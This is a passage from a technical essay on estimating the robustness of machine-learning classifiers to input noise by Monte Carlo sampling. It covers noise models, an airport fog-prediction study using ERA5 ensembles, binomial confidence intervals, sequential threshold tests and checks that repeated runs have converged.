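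Scher and Trügler describe the matrix as symmetric, so that a change from i to j is as likely as a change from j to i. Recording mistakes can violate this assumption. Suppose a clinic's form has "non-smoker" selected by default. Staff might forget to change it for 10% of smokers, but mistakenly record only 1% of non-smokers as smokers.

The distinction between recorded and true values matters here too. The clinic's staff record 10% of smokers as non-smokers and 1% of non-smokers as smokers. Suppose that 200 of its 1,000 patients smoke. Then 812 patients are recorded as non-smokers, of whom 20 smoke, so a record of "non-smoker" is wrong with probability 20/812, or 2.5%. The other 188 are recorded as smokers, of whom 8 do not smoke, so a record of "smoker" is wrong with probability 8/188, or 4.3%. A record of "smoker" is therefore more likely to be wrong, even though staff misrecord a larger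 share of smokers. An analyst who starts from the record and wants to estimate the true value needs 2.5% and 4.3%, not the clinic's error rates of 10% and 1%.

Many classifiers store a category as several columns of zeros and ones, one for each possible value. The analyst should change the category first and then fill in the columns to match, because perturbing the columns separately could produce a patient with two blood groups or none.

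### Simulators and image changes

Scher and Trügler also allow the noise model to be a process that generates samples, with no formula for the density, since the Monte Carlo estimate uses only the perturbed copies. Such a simulator can imitate the steps by which data reach the classifier. For a patient's weight, it might add the error of the scales, round the result to the nearest half kilogram and, in one record out of 500, move the decimal point. Writing down the density of this mixture would be tedious, but generating a sample takes a few lines of code. However, Schweimer and Scher's exact calculation for decision trees can no longer be used, because it needs probabilities for whole boxes of the input space.

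Images usually require a simulator, because adding independent noise to each pixel can represent a noisy camera sensor but not a tilted camera. For such cases, *PRoA* (Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend, 2022) uses "functional perturbations", in which a function changes the whole image according to one or two parameters, such as the angle of a rotation. Each draw consists of a random parameter value and the resulting image. Pixel noise is a special case in which the parameters are the amounts added to the pixels.

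One study tested image-recognition networks with rotations of up to 35 degrees in either direction (30 degrees for the larger ImageNet photographs), shifts of up to 30% of the image's width and height, and changes of up to 30% in size. It also varied hue, saturation, brightness and contrast, and blurred the images with a kernel whose squared radius was between 0 and 9.

A noise model needs a distribution over the parameters as well as a range, because the probability of a flip depends on how often each value occurs. PRoA does not state the distribution. Suppose the label of an image changes whenever the rotation exceeds 20 degrees in either direction. If all angles up to 35 degrees are equally likely, the flip probability is 0.43. If the angles are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, it is 0.05.

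Zhang and colleagues motivate their method with cameras on self-driving cars, which may produce rotated or blurred images on bumpy roads. They did not derive their ranges from measurements of such cameras, and some are severe. A normally trained network classified 18.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under random blurring, compared with 93.9% under random changes in saturation. These figures can be used to compare networks under the same conditions, but they do not measure how often a camera on a real road would cause an error.

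In *Robustness testing of AI systems*, Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021) began with the conditions in which the classifiers would be used. They tested two networks that recognise traffic signs, and considered changes in daylight and weather, rotated or damaged signs, and dirty or worn sensors. Both networks were fairly robust when the whole image became brighter or darker, but much less so when some parts became brighter and others darker, which is closer to how light falls on a real sign. Berghoff and colleagues note that conditions are easier to standardise in medical imaging and border control than on the road, so a narrower noise model may be enough in those settings.

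They also tested shifts and size changes together. Their score is the share of images for which no tested change within the permitted range produced a wrong label, so it measures worst-case robustness rather than a probability. It was 94.7% for shifts alone, 93.0% for size changes alone and 85.5% for the two combined. At most 5.3% of images failed because of shifts and at most 7.0% because of size changes, so at least 87.7% withstood both changes separately. Therefore, at least 2.2% of images failed only when the two changes were combined. An analyst who estimates flip probabilities for one kind of change at a time would miss these failures.

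### The fog study at Graz airport

Unlike the Iris and Ionosphere data, the weather data in Scher and Trügler's fog example came with an estimate of their own uncertainty.

The task is to predict whether visibility at the airport is below or above 10 km. This is a loose definition of fog, since meteorologists normally use a limit of 1 km. The inputs are ten weather variables from the nearest grid point of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces by combining observations with a forecasting model. The correct labels come from the local weather station.

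The data are hourly and cover 2022. Consecutive hours have similar weather, so a random split would put near-copies of the training data into the test set. Scher and Trügler avoided this by dividing the year into four-week blocks, with two weeks for training, one for validation and one for testing. They trained a two-layer neural network on ERA5's best guess of the weather, which is what most applications use.

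Besides its best guess of the weather, ERA5 contains an ensemble of ten alternative versions, called members. ECMWF describes the members of its forecast ensembles as realisations for the same time and place, generated with different perturbations. Each ERA5 member has a value for all ten variables, so the ensemble shows how large the errors are and which ones occur together. Scher and Trügler calculated a covariance matrix from the members for each test point and used it as the noise model for that point, so the analyst does not have to guess the 55 variances and covariances.

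Many test points had a robustness of nearly 1, so uncertainty in the weather data hardly affected those predictions. Some points had lower values, but none was below 0.5.

The absence of values below 0.5 suggests that no test point lies in a small pocket surrounded by the other class, but it is weak evidence that the predictions are reliable. As in the linear example, a flat boundary never gives a value below 0.5 when the noise is symmetric around the test point, so a network whose boundary is nearly flat across the range of the noise would produce the same result.

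The result also depends on centring the noise on the best guess. Alternatively, one can run the classifier directly on the ten members and count how many get the same label as the best guess. The average of the members can differ from the best guess and may lie on the other side of the boundary, in which case robustness could fall below 0.5 even with a flat boundary. However, with ten members, the robustness estimate can only be a multiple of 0.1.

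The ensemble is also coarser than the best guess. According to ECMWF's ERA5 documentation, the best guess is hourly at 31 km resolution, while the ensemble's atmospheric data are available every three hours at 63 km. At most one hour in three can therefore have its own ensemble, and Scher and Trügler do not explain how they matched the two. ECMWF also calculates its published ensemble standard deviations by dividing by ten, the number of members, instead of nine, which makes them about 5% smaller than the usual sample estimate. An analyst can avoid this problem by calculating the covariance from the individual members.

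It matters more whether the differences between members are as large as the actual errors. Rodwell, Richardson and colleagues (2017) describe a test of this for ensemble forecasts. In a reliable ensemble, the truth behaves like one more member, so the average error should equal the average spread over many dates. Scher and Trügler call the uncertainty information reliable, but they do not report this comparison for Graz. If the members resemble one another too closely, the many values near 1 are too high. Measurements from the weather station could be used as a check for variables such as temperature. However, a station measures the weather at one place and ERA5 describes a whole grid cell, so part of the difference between them would not be an error in ERA5.

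Ten members are also very few for ten variables. The covariance matrix depends on how each member deviates from the average of all ten. These deviations sum to zero, so the tenth follows from the other nine and the matrix has a rank of at most nine. This means that at least one weighted sum of the ten variables has no noise in the model. The matrix is not positive definite, so it fails JCGM's condition and the usual formula for the normal density does not apply. The analyst can still sample by multiplying each member's deviation by a separate random draw from the standard normal distribution, adding up the results and dividing by √9 = 3. But if the classifier's decision depended only on the weighted sum without noise, its predictions would seem perfectly robust however uncertain the weather was.

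The variances in the other directions are also imprecise. With a flat boundary, only the standard deviation of the score matters. If the members are independent draws from a normal distribution, an estimate of this standard deviation from ten members will be between 55% and 145% of the correct value in 95% of cases. For a test point two standard deviations from the boundary, the correct robustness is 0.977, but estimates in that range would give values from 0.916 to 0.9999. Pooling members from hours with similar weather would make the estimate steadier, but would require assuming that those hours have the same uncertainty. Drawing more perturbed copies would not help, because every copy relies on the same ten members.

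## Drawing samples and measuring the sampling error

Once the noise model is ready, the analyst estimates the flip probability in five steps:

1. Run the classifier on the test point and record the label.
2. Draw N perturbations from the noise model, each independent of the others.
3. Add each perturbation to the test point and run the classifier on the result.
4. Count the copies whose label differs from the recorded one. Call this number k.
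5. Report the fraction p̂ = k/N, together with an interval that shows how far chance could have moved it from the true flip probability p.

The procedure needs only the classifier's labels, but the classifier must give the same input the same label every time. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProCerDCL*, tested this while checking whether compiling neural networks into faster code changes their predictions. For one small digit-recognition network, 4 of 25,088 results changed when it processed the perturbed copies one at a time instead of in batches of 256. This rate of 0.00016 would distort only very small flip probabilities.

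### The standard error

Each draw contributes a 1 if the label flips, with probability p, and a 0 otherwise. The mean of such a variable is p, and its variance is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The variances of independent draws add up, so the number of flips k has variance Np(1 − p). Dividing k by N divides the variance by N², which leaves p(1 − p)/N. The standard error, or typical size of the sampling error, is the square root:

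SE = √( p(1 − p)/N ).

In the two-feature example with the test point (1, 1), the exact flip probability is 0.0385. With 10,000 draws, the standard error is √(0.0385 × 0.9615/10,000) ≈ 0.0019, so most estimates would fall between 0.035 and 0.042. Halving the standard error takes four times as many draws. The standard error is largest when the flip probability is 0.5, so with 10,000 draws it never exceeds 0.005.

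When the flip probability p is small, the relative error matters more than the absolute error. Dividing the standard error by p gives roughly 1/√(Np), where Np is the expected number of flips. The example has 385 expected flips and a relative error of about 5%. If p were 0.0001 with the same N, the standard error would be as large as p.

### Intervals around the estimate

The analyst does not know p, so to get the usual 95% interval, they use p̂ in its place in the standard error formula and extend 1.96 standard errors to either side of p̂. Suppose the prediction flips for 371 of 10,000 copies in the example. The estimate is 0.0371 and the interval runs from 0.0334 to 0.0408, which contains the true value.

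This interval assumes that p̂ is approximately normally distributed, which is a poor assumption when there are few flips. The exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, avoids it. Its upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer flips would have a probability of only 2.5%, so it solves

Σ C(N, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = 0.025, with i running from 0 to k,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i draws out of N. The lower limit is the value at which k or more flips would have a probability of 2.5%, or zero if there are no flips. Standard statistical software calculates both. For 10,000 draws, the two intervals compare as follows:

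| Flips | Estimate | Normal interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 371 | 0.0371 | 0.0334 to 0.0408 | 0.0335 to 0.0410 |
| 20 | 0.0020 | 0.00112 to 0.00288 | 0.00122 to 0.00309 |
| 2 | 0.0002 | −0.00008 to 0.00048 | 0.00002 to 0.00072 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0.00037 |

The normal interval is adequate in the first row but unusable in the last. If p is 0.0001, 37% of all sets of 10,000 draws contain no flip, and for those sets the normal interval contains only zero. It therefore contains the true value only 63% of the time, compared with 98% for the exact interval.

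Bai and Lam (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators*, compare several intervals for small probabilities. An interval is valid if, for every p and N, it contains the true value at least as often as its stated confidence level. The exact interval is valid, though somewhat wider than necessary. The normal interval and Wilson's interval, a popular refinement of it, are not. A common rule of thumb is to trust the normal interval once there are, say, 30 flips. Bai and Lam point out that this is circular, because inferring from 30 observed flips that Np is large already relies on the kind of approximation the rule is meant to justify. Since the exact interval takes almost no time to compute, there is little reason to use the others for a single test point.

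### What zero flips show

Many predictions produce no flips at all, but their robustness may still be below 1. Li and colleagues note that if the true flip probability were 1%, 100 draws would contain no flips 37% of the time.

If the flip probability is p, the probability of no flips in N draws is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which is about 3/N because −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0. With no flips in 10,000 draws, the 95% upper limit on p is therefore 0.0003. The table gives 0.00037 because it uses a two-sided interval, which allows only 2.5% for an error in this direction and so raises the limit to about 3.7/N.

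To show that a flip probability is below one in a million, the analyst would need about three million draws without a flip. More efficient sampling methods exist for probabilities this small.

### Choosing the number of draws in advance

Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient number of draws before sampling begins, whatever the value of p. The probability that the estimate is off by t or more is at most 2e^(−2Nt²). Setting this to an acceptable error probability δ gives

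N = ln(2/δ) / (2t²).

Hoeffding's inequality guarantees an estimate within 0.01 of the true value with 95% confidence when N = ln(40)/0.0002, or 18,445 draws. Several estimators in Zhao's survey use this inequality, and PRoA, a method for rotated and blurred images, uses an adaptive version.

Because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any value of p, it requires many draws. If the analyst knew that p was about 0.0385, the standard error formula would give about 1,420 draws for the same accuracy, roughly one-thirteenth as many. It is therefore reasonable to use Hoeffding's inequality to plan the number of draws and the exact binomial interval to report the sampling error.

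### Testing against a threshold

Sometimes the user only needs to know whether the flip probability p is below a limit, such as 1%. If p is 0.3, a few hundred draws are enough to show that it is above the limit, so there is no need to estimate it to three decimal places.

*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool for this purpose called PROVERO. The user chooses a threshold θ, a margin η and an error probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, PROVERO answers "yes" if p is at most θ and "no" if p is above θ + η. If p lies between θ and θ + η, either answer is acceptable.

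The simplest way to decide is to take a fixed number of draws and compare p̂ with the middle of the margin. Baluta and colleagues calculate this number as 12 ln(1/δ)/η², which is over 55 million for η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01. At 70.9 milliseconds per image, a large network would need more than 1,083 hours on a graphics processor.

PROVERO saves draws by trying easier questions first. Distinguishing p ≤ θ₁ from p > θ₂ takes

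N = (√(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂))² / (θ₂ − θ₁)² · ln(1/δ)

draws, so a wide gap between the two levels is cheap to test. Suppose the threshold is 0.1, the margin is 0.001 and p is really 0.3. Distinguishing 0.1 from 0.101 would take 4.6 million draws. Distinguishing 0.15 from 0.25 takes about 870, and if p is above 0.25 it is certainly above 0.101. PROVERO alternates between pairs of levels below the threshold and pairs above it, and halves the gap each time until it reaches an answer or the gap is as small as η. Each test gets only a share of δ, so that the total error probability stays within the limit. In this example, PROVERO needs 4,246 draws to answer "no".

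On networks that recognise handwritten digits, PROVERO used 80,424 draws per image on average, 687 times fewer than the fixed number of 55 million. On large networks for ImageNet photographs, it used about 74 times fewer. These factors overstate the method's advantage because the fixed number is unnecessarily high. The one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality is enough for this decision and gives 2 ln(1/δ)/η², or 9.2 million draws. Compared with that, PROVERO used about 115 times fewer draws on the digit networks and about 12 times fewer on the ImageNet networks.

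A "yes" only shows that the flip probability is at most the threshold plus the margin. The digit test used a threshold of 0.0001 and a margin of 0.001, so the flip probability could be as high as 0.0011, eleven times the threshold, after a "yes".

### Why repeated checking breaks an ordinary interval

A simpler kind of early stopping is to calculate a 95% interval after every batch of draws and stop as soon as it lies entirely below or above the threshold. But a 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value only when it is calculated once, at a sample size fixed in advance. Each additional check is another chance to miss, and an unlucky run of draws that pushes the interval across the threshold ends the sampling. With ten evenly spaced checks, a normal interval has about a 19% chance of missing the true value at least once, and that chance approaches 100% as the checks continue.

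Li and colleagues correct for repeated checks in two ways. The first allows an error probability of δ/T at each of T planned checks, so the chance that any interval misses the true value is at most δ. The second uses a confidence sequence, a series of wider intervals constructed so that, with probability 1 − δ, they all contain the true value. With either correction, the test returns "yes" when the upper limit is at or below θ and "no" when the lower limit is above θ + η. It stops without a result if it reaches a maximum number of draws first.

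Li and colleagues compared this test with PROVERO on neural networks for image recognition. For each image, both methods searched for the largest amount of noise at which the flip probability still passed the test. PROVERO used 3.6 to 4.2 times as many draws. Part of the difference comes from the option to give no verdict, which PROVERO lacks. When Li and colleagues required their own method to give a verdict every time, PROVERO used only 2.4 to 2.5 times as many draws as the confidence-sequence version.

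Allowing a check to stop early can also increase the number of draws it needs. In a separate experiment on compiled networks, the median check against a threshold of 0.001 took 13,312 draws. A single check planned in advance, with the same 1% error probability, would need 4,603 draws if none showed a failure. An analyst who expects no flips may therefore do better with a fixed number of draws.

Trying several noise levels creates a similar problem. The maximum number of tests per search ranged from 22 to 32, depending on the image and network. With a 1% error probability per test, confidence in the final result falls from 99% to between 68% and 78%. Dividing the error probability among the tests restored 99% confidence but required about 1.5 times as many draws.

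The analyst can also keep sampling until a chosen number of flips has occurred, which sets the relative error in advance. Thirty flips give a relative error of about 18%, whatever p is. The number of draws is then random, so the exact interval needs a different formula, which Bai and Lam provide. Reaching thirty flips takes 30/p draws on average, so the analyst also needs a plan for predictions that almost never flip.

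### Does the number of features matter?

Scher and Trügler say that their sampling method suits only inputs with few features, because exploring the whole area around a test point with many features would take a huge number of draws. They did not test this claim, and the largest input in their examples has 32 features.

Adding features does not by itself increase the number of random samples needed. Each draw is a yes-or-no observation with probability p of a yes, and the standard error depends only on p and the number of draws, N. If p is 0.0385, 10,000 draws give a standard error of 0.0019 whether the classifier has two features or 150,000. Similarly, a pollster does not need to interview more voters because voters differ from one another in more ways. A grid does require more points as features are added. Trying ten values of each feature takes 100 points for two features and 10³² points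 for 32 features.

Whether any perturbation can change the label is a different question, and answering it requires exploring the whole area. Sampling cannot settle it, even with two features, because the draws can always miss a small enough region where the label changes. In this context, Scher and Trügler refer to research on formal guarantees for neural networks, much of which tries to rule out every label change within a given region.

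Experiments by Li and colleagues provide some evidence that inputs with many more features don't require proportionally more draws. For a network called ResNet-50, one version of their method used 110,500 draws per search on CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 features, and 200,500 on ImageNet photographs, which have 150,528. That is less than twice as many draws for 49 times as many features. The increase may have nothing to do with sampling error, since the search runs more tests when the network tolerates more noise before failing.

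Each draw takes longer when the input and the classifier are larger. Baluta and colleagues report about 0.003 seconds per draw for their ImageNet networks, so 10,000 draws would take about half a minute.

### An exact check with decision trees

Decision trees make it possible to compare the sampled estimate with an exact answer. A tree's thresholds divide the input space into boxes. Schweimer and Scher find each box's label by running the tree on its centre, then calculate the exact answer by adding up the noise probabilities of all the boxes that share the test point's label.

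For example, consider a tree that compares x₁ with 1 and x₂ with 2 and 4. The thresholds create 2 × 3 = 6 boxes. Suppose the tree assigns class 1 to the box with x₁ above 1 and x₂ between 2 and 4, and also to the box with x₁ below 1 and x₂ above 4. The test point is (2, 3), with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1 in each feature. A noisy copy stays in the first box with probability 0.841 × 0.683 = 0.57 and lands in the second with probability 0.159 × 0.159 = 0.03. The robustness is the sum, 0.60. The second box counts even though boxes of other classes lie between it and the test point, because robustness depends only on the label each copy receives.

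Calculating the robustness of a random forest, which combines the votes of many trees, requires the thresholds of all its trees at once. Averaging the robustness of the individual trees can give the wrong answer. Suppose a forest has three trees that agree on the test point, and noise flips each tree's prediction with probability 0.1. The majority vote flips with probability 0.1 if the same perturbations flip all three trees, but it never flips if no perturbation flips more than one.

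Schweimer and Scher tested their method on nine decision trees by comparing its results with estimates from 1,000,000 random draws. The trees classified images of handwritten digits shrunk to between 3 × 3 and 10 × 10 pixels, so the inputs had 9 to 100 features. For each tree, they calculated the robustness of the first ten test images both ways. The coefficient of determination, R², was at least 0.9999 for every tree, where 1 means a perfect match. The values first differed in the third decimal place. The results were similar when they increased the noise.

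They conclude that sampling still works well with 100 features and that a difference would appear only with more. The standard error gives no reason to expect such a difference. With a million draws, it is at most 0.0005 for any number of features, so occasional differences in the third decimal place are normal.

The comparison is a good check of the sampling procedure but a weak test of how well it works in high dimensions. It used only ten images per tree. The trees for 100-feature inputs had a depth of at most 5 and so at most 31 thresholds, which means at least 69 of the 100 pixels had no effect on the label. The standard error does not depend on n, and this is stronger evidence than the experiment that the procedure works in high dimensions.

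Dimension is a more serious obstacle for the exact method. Schweimer and Scher timed it on a small random forest with 25 features and five trees of depth 3. For ten images, the calculation involved 5,736 to 48,128 boxes and took 153 to 927 seconds per image on one processor core. They then skipped all boxes outside a region that contains 99% of the noise, which left 24 to 3,848 boxes and reduced the time to between 1 and 99 seconds, but introduced an error of at most one percentage point. In a test on the Iris data, the actual error appeared only in the fifth decimal place.

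By contrast, a prediction from this forest requires at most 15 comparisons between a feature and a threshold, so a million draws require at most 15 million comparisons. For larger forests with many features, the boxes quickly exceed the available storage. Scher and Trügler suggested that numerical integration over the regions with the same label should in principle work in high dimensions. When Schweimer and Scher tried standard integration software on noise models without a convenient formula, the results were often unstable and unreliable, especially for large boxes.

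### What becomes harder with more features

The noise becomes harder to describe as the number of features grows. A covariance matrix for n features contains n(n + 1)/2 separate numbers, which is 55 for ten features, 5,050 for 100, and 4.7 million for a small colour photograph with 3,072 features. Estimating these numbers without further assumptions takes more repeated measurements than there are features.

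Analysts can avoid most of this work by tracing the errors to a few common causes or using a simulator. Scher and Trügler also suggest describing the noise with principal components, the few directions in which the data vary most. They acknowledge that this fails when noise affects every feature independently, because the leading components hardly represent such noise.

When noise is spread evenly over a ball in high dimensions, nearly all perturbations are almost as long as the radius. The median length is about 71% of the radius with two features and over 99.97% with 3,072. An analyst who sets the radius to the largest plausible error would therefore test almost only errors of about that size. Li and colleagues note this concentration in their own experiments, which used uniform noise within a ball. Drawing more samples would make the estimated flip probability for this noise more precise,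 but it would not add the smaller errors that are common in practice.

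## Checking convergence across repeated runs

A binomial interval measures the sampling error of an estimate from a single run. Scher and Trügler instead repeated the whole calculation 20 times for the Iris and Ionosphere datasets, with 10,000 draws per test point in each run. Each run produced a robustness value for every test point, and they calculated the correlation between these values for each of the 190 pairs of runs. All the correlations were above 0.999, and they concluded that the estimates had converged. They ran the same check on the fog classifier, again with 20 runs, and all the correlations were also above 0.999.

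### What the correlation measures

The estimate for a test point in one run is its true robustness plus a sampling error. Let V be the variance of the true robustness across the test points, and let v be the average variance of the sampling error, which is the mean of p(1 − p)/N. Sampling errors are independent of the true values, so the estimates in one run have a variance of about V + v across the test points. Two runs have the same true values but independent errors, so their covariance is about V. The expected correlation is the covariance divided by the variance:

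correlation ≈ V/(V + v).

This is a special case of a formula that dates from 1904. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* (Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde, 2020) shows that independent errors in two variables multiply their true correlation by 1/√((1 + v₁/V₁)(1 + v₂/V₂)). For two runs of the same estimate, the true correlation is 1 and both runs have the same variances, which leaves V/(V + v). Medical researchers use the same ratio, called the intraclass correlation coefficient, to describe how well a measurement distinguishes between patients.

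Suppose the true robustness has a standard deviation of 0.15 across the test points, so V is 0.0225, and the mean of p(1 − p) is 0.09. The expected correlation then depends on the number of draws as follows:

| Draws per test point | Typical sampling error, √v | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.962 |
| 1,000 | 0.0095 | 0.996 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.9996 |

A correlation of 0.999 corresponds to v/V = 0.001/0.999, whose square root is 0.032. Passing the check therefore means the typical sampling error is below about 3.2% of the standard deviation between test points. In the example, this is an error of 0.0047, which takes about 4,000 draws to reach.

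Small differences between correlations near 1 can represent large differences in error. Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, mention a comparison of two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out. Connecting the meters in series, so that both measured the same breath, raised the correlation from 0.992 to 0.996. If both meters had equal errors, the share of the variance due to measurement error fell by half, from 0.8% to 0.4%.

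### Passing with an uncertain decision

The correlation summarises all the test points, but a user may need a decision about just one. Suppose an insurance company sends every prediction with a robustness below 0.95 to a human assessor. One applicant's prediction has a true robustness of 0.951, so it should not go to the assessor. With 10,000 draws, the standard error is 0.0022, and the estimate would fall below 0.95 in about 31% of runs. On average, six of the 20 runs would give the wrong decision for this applicant, even if every pair of runs had a correlation above 0.999.

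A software fault that affects a single test point can also go unnoticed. In a set of 1,000 test points with the same spread as before, a change of 0.05 in one estimate between two runs could lower the correlation by only about 0.00006. With 10,000 draws, a change that large is at least seven times the standard deviation of the difference between two runs, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

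### Failing with accurate estimates

The check can fail when the estimates are accurate but the test points all have similar robustness. Suppose the true robustness values average 0.999, with a standard deviation of 0.0005. With 10,000 draws per test point, the typical sampling error is about 0.0003, which is small enough for most purposes. But the variance of the true values, V, is only 2.5 times the sampling variance, v, so the expected correlation between runs is 0.71. Raising that correlation to 0.999 would take about four million draws per test point.

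If all test points have the same robustness, the expected correlation between runs is zero, however many draws the analyst takes. Bland and Altman (2003), in *Applying the Right Statistics*, make this point about repeated measurements of a single patient. If a run produces no flips, its estimates have no variance and the correlation is undefined.

The choice of test points therefore affects the result. In Bland and Altman's breathing data from 1986, the correlation between the two meters was 0.94 for all subjects, but 0.88 for those with readings below 500 litres per minute and 0.90 for those above. The correlation was lower within each group because the true values varied less, not because the meters were less accurate.

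The fog classifier passed the check even though many of its test points had a robustness of nearly 1. A small number of fragile predictions is enough to produce this result. Suppose 90% of test points never flip and the robustness of the other 10% is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. With 10,000 draws, the expected correlation between runs is 0.9998. Nearly all the variance comes from the fragile 10%, so the high correlation doesn't show that the most robust predictions keep the same order from run to run.

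### Errors that every run shares

Repeated runs only reveal errors that change from run to run. *How Replicates Can Inform Potential Users of a Measurement Procedure* (Vach and Gerke, 2021) gives the example of a scan that measures the active part of a tumour. Inflammation around the tumour looks like active tissue, so every repeat of the scan overestimates the size. The repeats agree closely, so a researcher who relied on them would underestimate the measurement error.

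A wrong noise model or a coding mistake has the same effect on robustness estimates, because every run shares it. In the linear example with the test point (1, 1), the noise in each feature has a standard deviation of 0.8 and a variance of 0.64. Many software functions expect the standard deviation. If the analyst enters 0.64 by mistake, all 20 runs will give a flip probability of about 0.014 instead of the correct 0.0385.

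The runs must also use different random numbers. If every run uses the same seed, the draws are identical, so the correlation is exactly 1 and the check passes even if the estimates have not converged.

To save time, a program may generate one set of perturbations per run and apply it to every test point. An unlucky set can then raise or lower many estimates together. Checking the correlation between runs can miss much of this error, because adding the same amount to every value in a list does not change its correlation with another list. Bland and Altman showed this in 2003 with simulated measurements. Adding 2 units to every reading from one method left the correlation at 0.86.

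### Comparing the runs with the binomial prediction

For independent draws, the standard deviation of a test point's estimates across runs should be close to √(p(1 − p)/N). Repeating the calculation is therefore mainly useful as a test of the program, and comparing the observed spread with this predicted value is a better test than the correlation.

The observed standard deviation is imprecise with only 20 runs. For a test point with a reasonable number of flips in each run, the observed value should be between 0.68 and 1.31 times the predicted value in about 95% of cases. Averaging over many test points makes the comparison more precise. With 100 test points and independent draws throughout, the average ratio of observed to predicted variance should be within about 6% of 1.

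A ratio of observed to predicted standard deviation far below 1 suggests that the runs share random numbers, while a ratio far above 1 suggests that the draws within a run are not independent. For example, a simulator might mistakenly generate one calibration error per batch of 100 copies instead of one per copy. If the copies in a batch always flipped together, 10,000 draws would contain only 100 independent observations, and the standard deviation across runs would be ten times the predicted value. The binomial interval from a single run would be far too narrow, but comparing repeated runs would reveal the problem.

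Some methods for estimating rare flips, such as splitting, use dependent samples by design, so the binomial formula does not apply to them. Their sampling error can be measured from repeated runs instead.

### More useful results to report

The standard deviation across runs is easy to interpret when reported for each test point, because it is in the same units as the robustness. Bland and Altman recommend a similar measure for medical instruments, the repeatability coefficient, which is twice the standard deviation of the differences between pairs of repeated measurements. About 95% of the differences should be smaller than this coefficient. With 10,000 draws, the standard error is at most 0.005, so the coefficient is at most 2 × √2 × 0.005 = 0.014.

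The largest absolute difference between any two runs can reveal a fault in a single test point. It should be reported with the number of runs and test points, because it tends to grow with both. Across 20 runs, the highest and lowest estimates for one test point are on average 3.7 standard errors apart. For a flip probability of 0.0385 and 10,000 draws, that gap is about 0.007, which would be no cause for concern.

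If the analyst wants to rank predictions by robustness, the order should be stable across runs too. Two test points with flip probabilities of 0.030 and 0.032 would appear in the wrong order in about 21% of runs with 10,000 draws. Vach and Gerke describe the smallest detectable difference, which is 2.33 times the standard deviation of a single measurement. Two points whose true values differ by this much will appear in the correct order 95% of the time. With 10,000 draws and flip probabilities near 0.03, the smallest detectable difference is about 0.004.

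A rank correlation between two runs measures how stable the whole order is. It would also have given Scher and Trügler a baseline for their comparison with counterfactual distance.

When a decision depends on a threshold, the analyst can report the share of runs in which each test point falls below it. The insurance applicant would fall below it in about 30% of runs, so one run is not enough to decide the case.

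The final estimate should combine the draws from all the runs. Twenty runs of 10,000 draws give 200,000 draws per test point, which reduces the standard error by a factor of √20 ≈ 4.5. For the applicant with a robustness of 0.951, the standard error falls from 0.0022 to 0.0005, and the chance of a wrong decision falls from 31% to about 2%.

### The adaptive procedure in metrology

Sampling can also continue until the results are stable, rather than for a fixed number of draws. *Stopping rules for Monte Carlo methods of martingale difference type* (2025) explains that a simulation of fixed length may stop too soon if the estimate converges slowly, but computing budgets rule out sampling forever.

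The JCGM guide contains an adaptive procedure for measured quantities. It calculates four results, namely a best estimate, its standard uncertainty, and the lower and upper ends of an interval that contains the quantity with a chosen probability q. The steps are:

1. Choose how many digits of the standard uncertainty are meaningful, normally one or two.
2. Set the batch size to 10,000 trials or 100/(1 − q), whichever is larger. For a 95% interval, 100/(1 − q) is 2,000, so each batch has 10,000 trials.
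3. Run two batches and calculate the four results separately for each.
4. For each result, calculate the standard error of its average over the h batches so far, s = √( Σ(yᵣ − ȳ)² / (h(h − 1)) ), where yᵣ is the result from batch r and ȳ is the average.
5. Calculate the standard uncertainty from all the trials together, and set the tolerance δ to half a unit in its last meaningful digit. If the uncertainty is 0.00035 g with two meaningful digits, δ is 0.000005 g.
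6. If 2s is greater than δ for any of the four results, run another batch and return to step 4. Otherwise, stop and calculate the final results from all the trials.

When estimating flip probabilities, it is better to choose the tolerance directly, based on the accuracy needed for the decision, than to derive it from the standard uncertainty as this procedure does. Each draw gives only a 0 or a 1, so the standard uncertainty in step 5 would be √(p(1 − p)), which describes the variation between single draws. For a flip probability of 0.0385, it is 0.19, or 0.2 to one significant digit, which gives a tolerance of 0.05, larger than the flip probability itself.

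The interval isn't useful either, because its endpoints could only be 0 or 1. JCGM requires a continuous distribution for the interval, but allows users who don't need the interval to leave its endpoints out of the stopping test.

The rule can also stop too early. After two batches, 2s is the difference between the two estimates. If the flip probability is 0.0385 and the tolerance is 0.001, two batches of 10,000 draws will differ by no more than 0.001 about 30% of the time by chance. The procedure then stops after 20,000 draws, and the combined estimate has only about a 55% chance of being within 0.001 of the true value.

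Pantić, Burger and colleagues found the same problem when they ran the procedure 10,000 times on a pressure measurement (*Performance of Adaptive Monte Carlo Procedures Using Differential Pressure Measurement Model*, 2022). About 7% of the runs stopped after the second batch, and about 83% of those gave results outside the tolerance. The ends of the interval were within the tolerance in slightly less than 90% of all runs, instead of the intended 95%.

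Replacing the factor 2 with a value from the t-distribution (12.7 after two batches) raised the success rate to about 97%. With either factor, the best estimate was within the tolerance more than 95% of the time, because it stabilises sooner than the ends of the interval and sampling continues until they stabilise too. A flip probability estimated on its own would not get these extra batches.

PTB (2010), Germany's national metrology institute, also announced an adaptive scheme, which it had tested in simulations and described as highly reliable. For independent draws, however, the analyst need not estimate the standard error from batches, because the binomial formula gives it directly. In this example, two standard errors equal 0.001 at about 148,000 draws. A small pilot run can provide the rough value of p needed for this calculation.

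JCGM recommends a stricter tolerance of δ/5 when the Monte Carlo results are used to validate another calculation. This tolerance requires about 25 times as many trials. In an example with the sum of four normally distributed quantities, the procedure stopped after 1.23 million trials in one run and 1.02 million in another.

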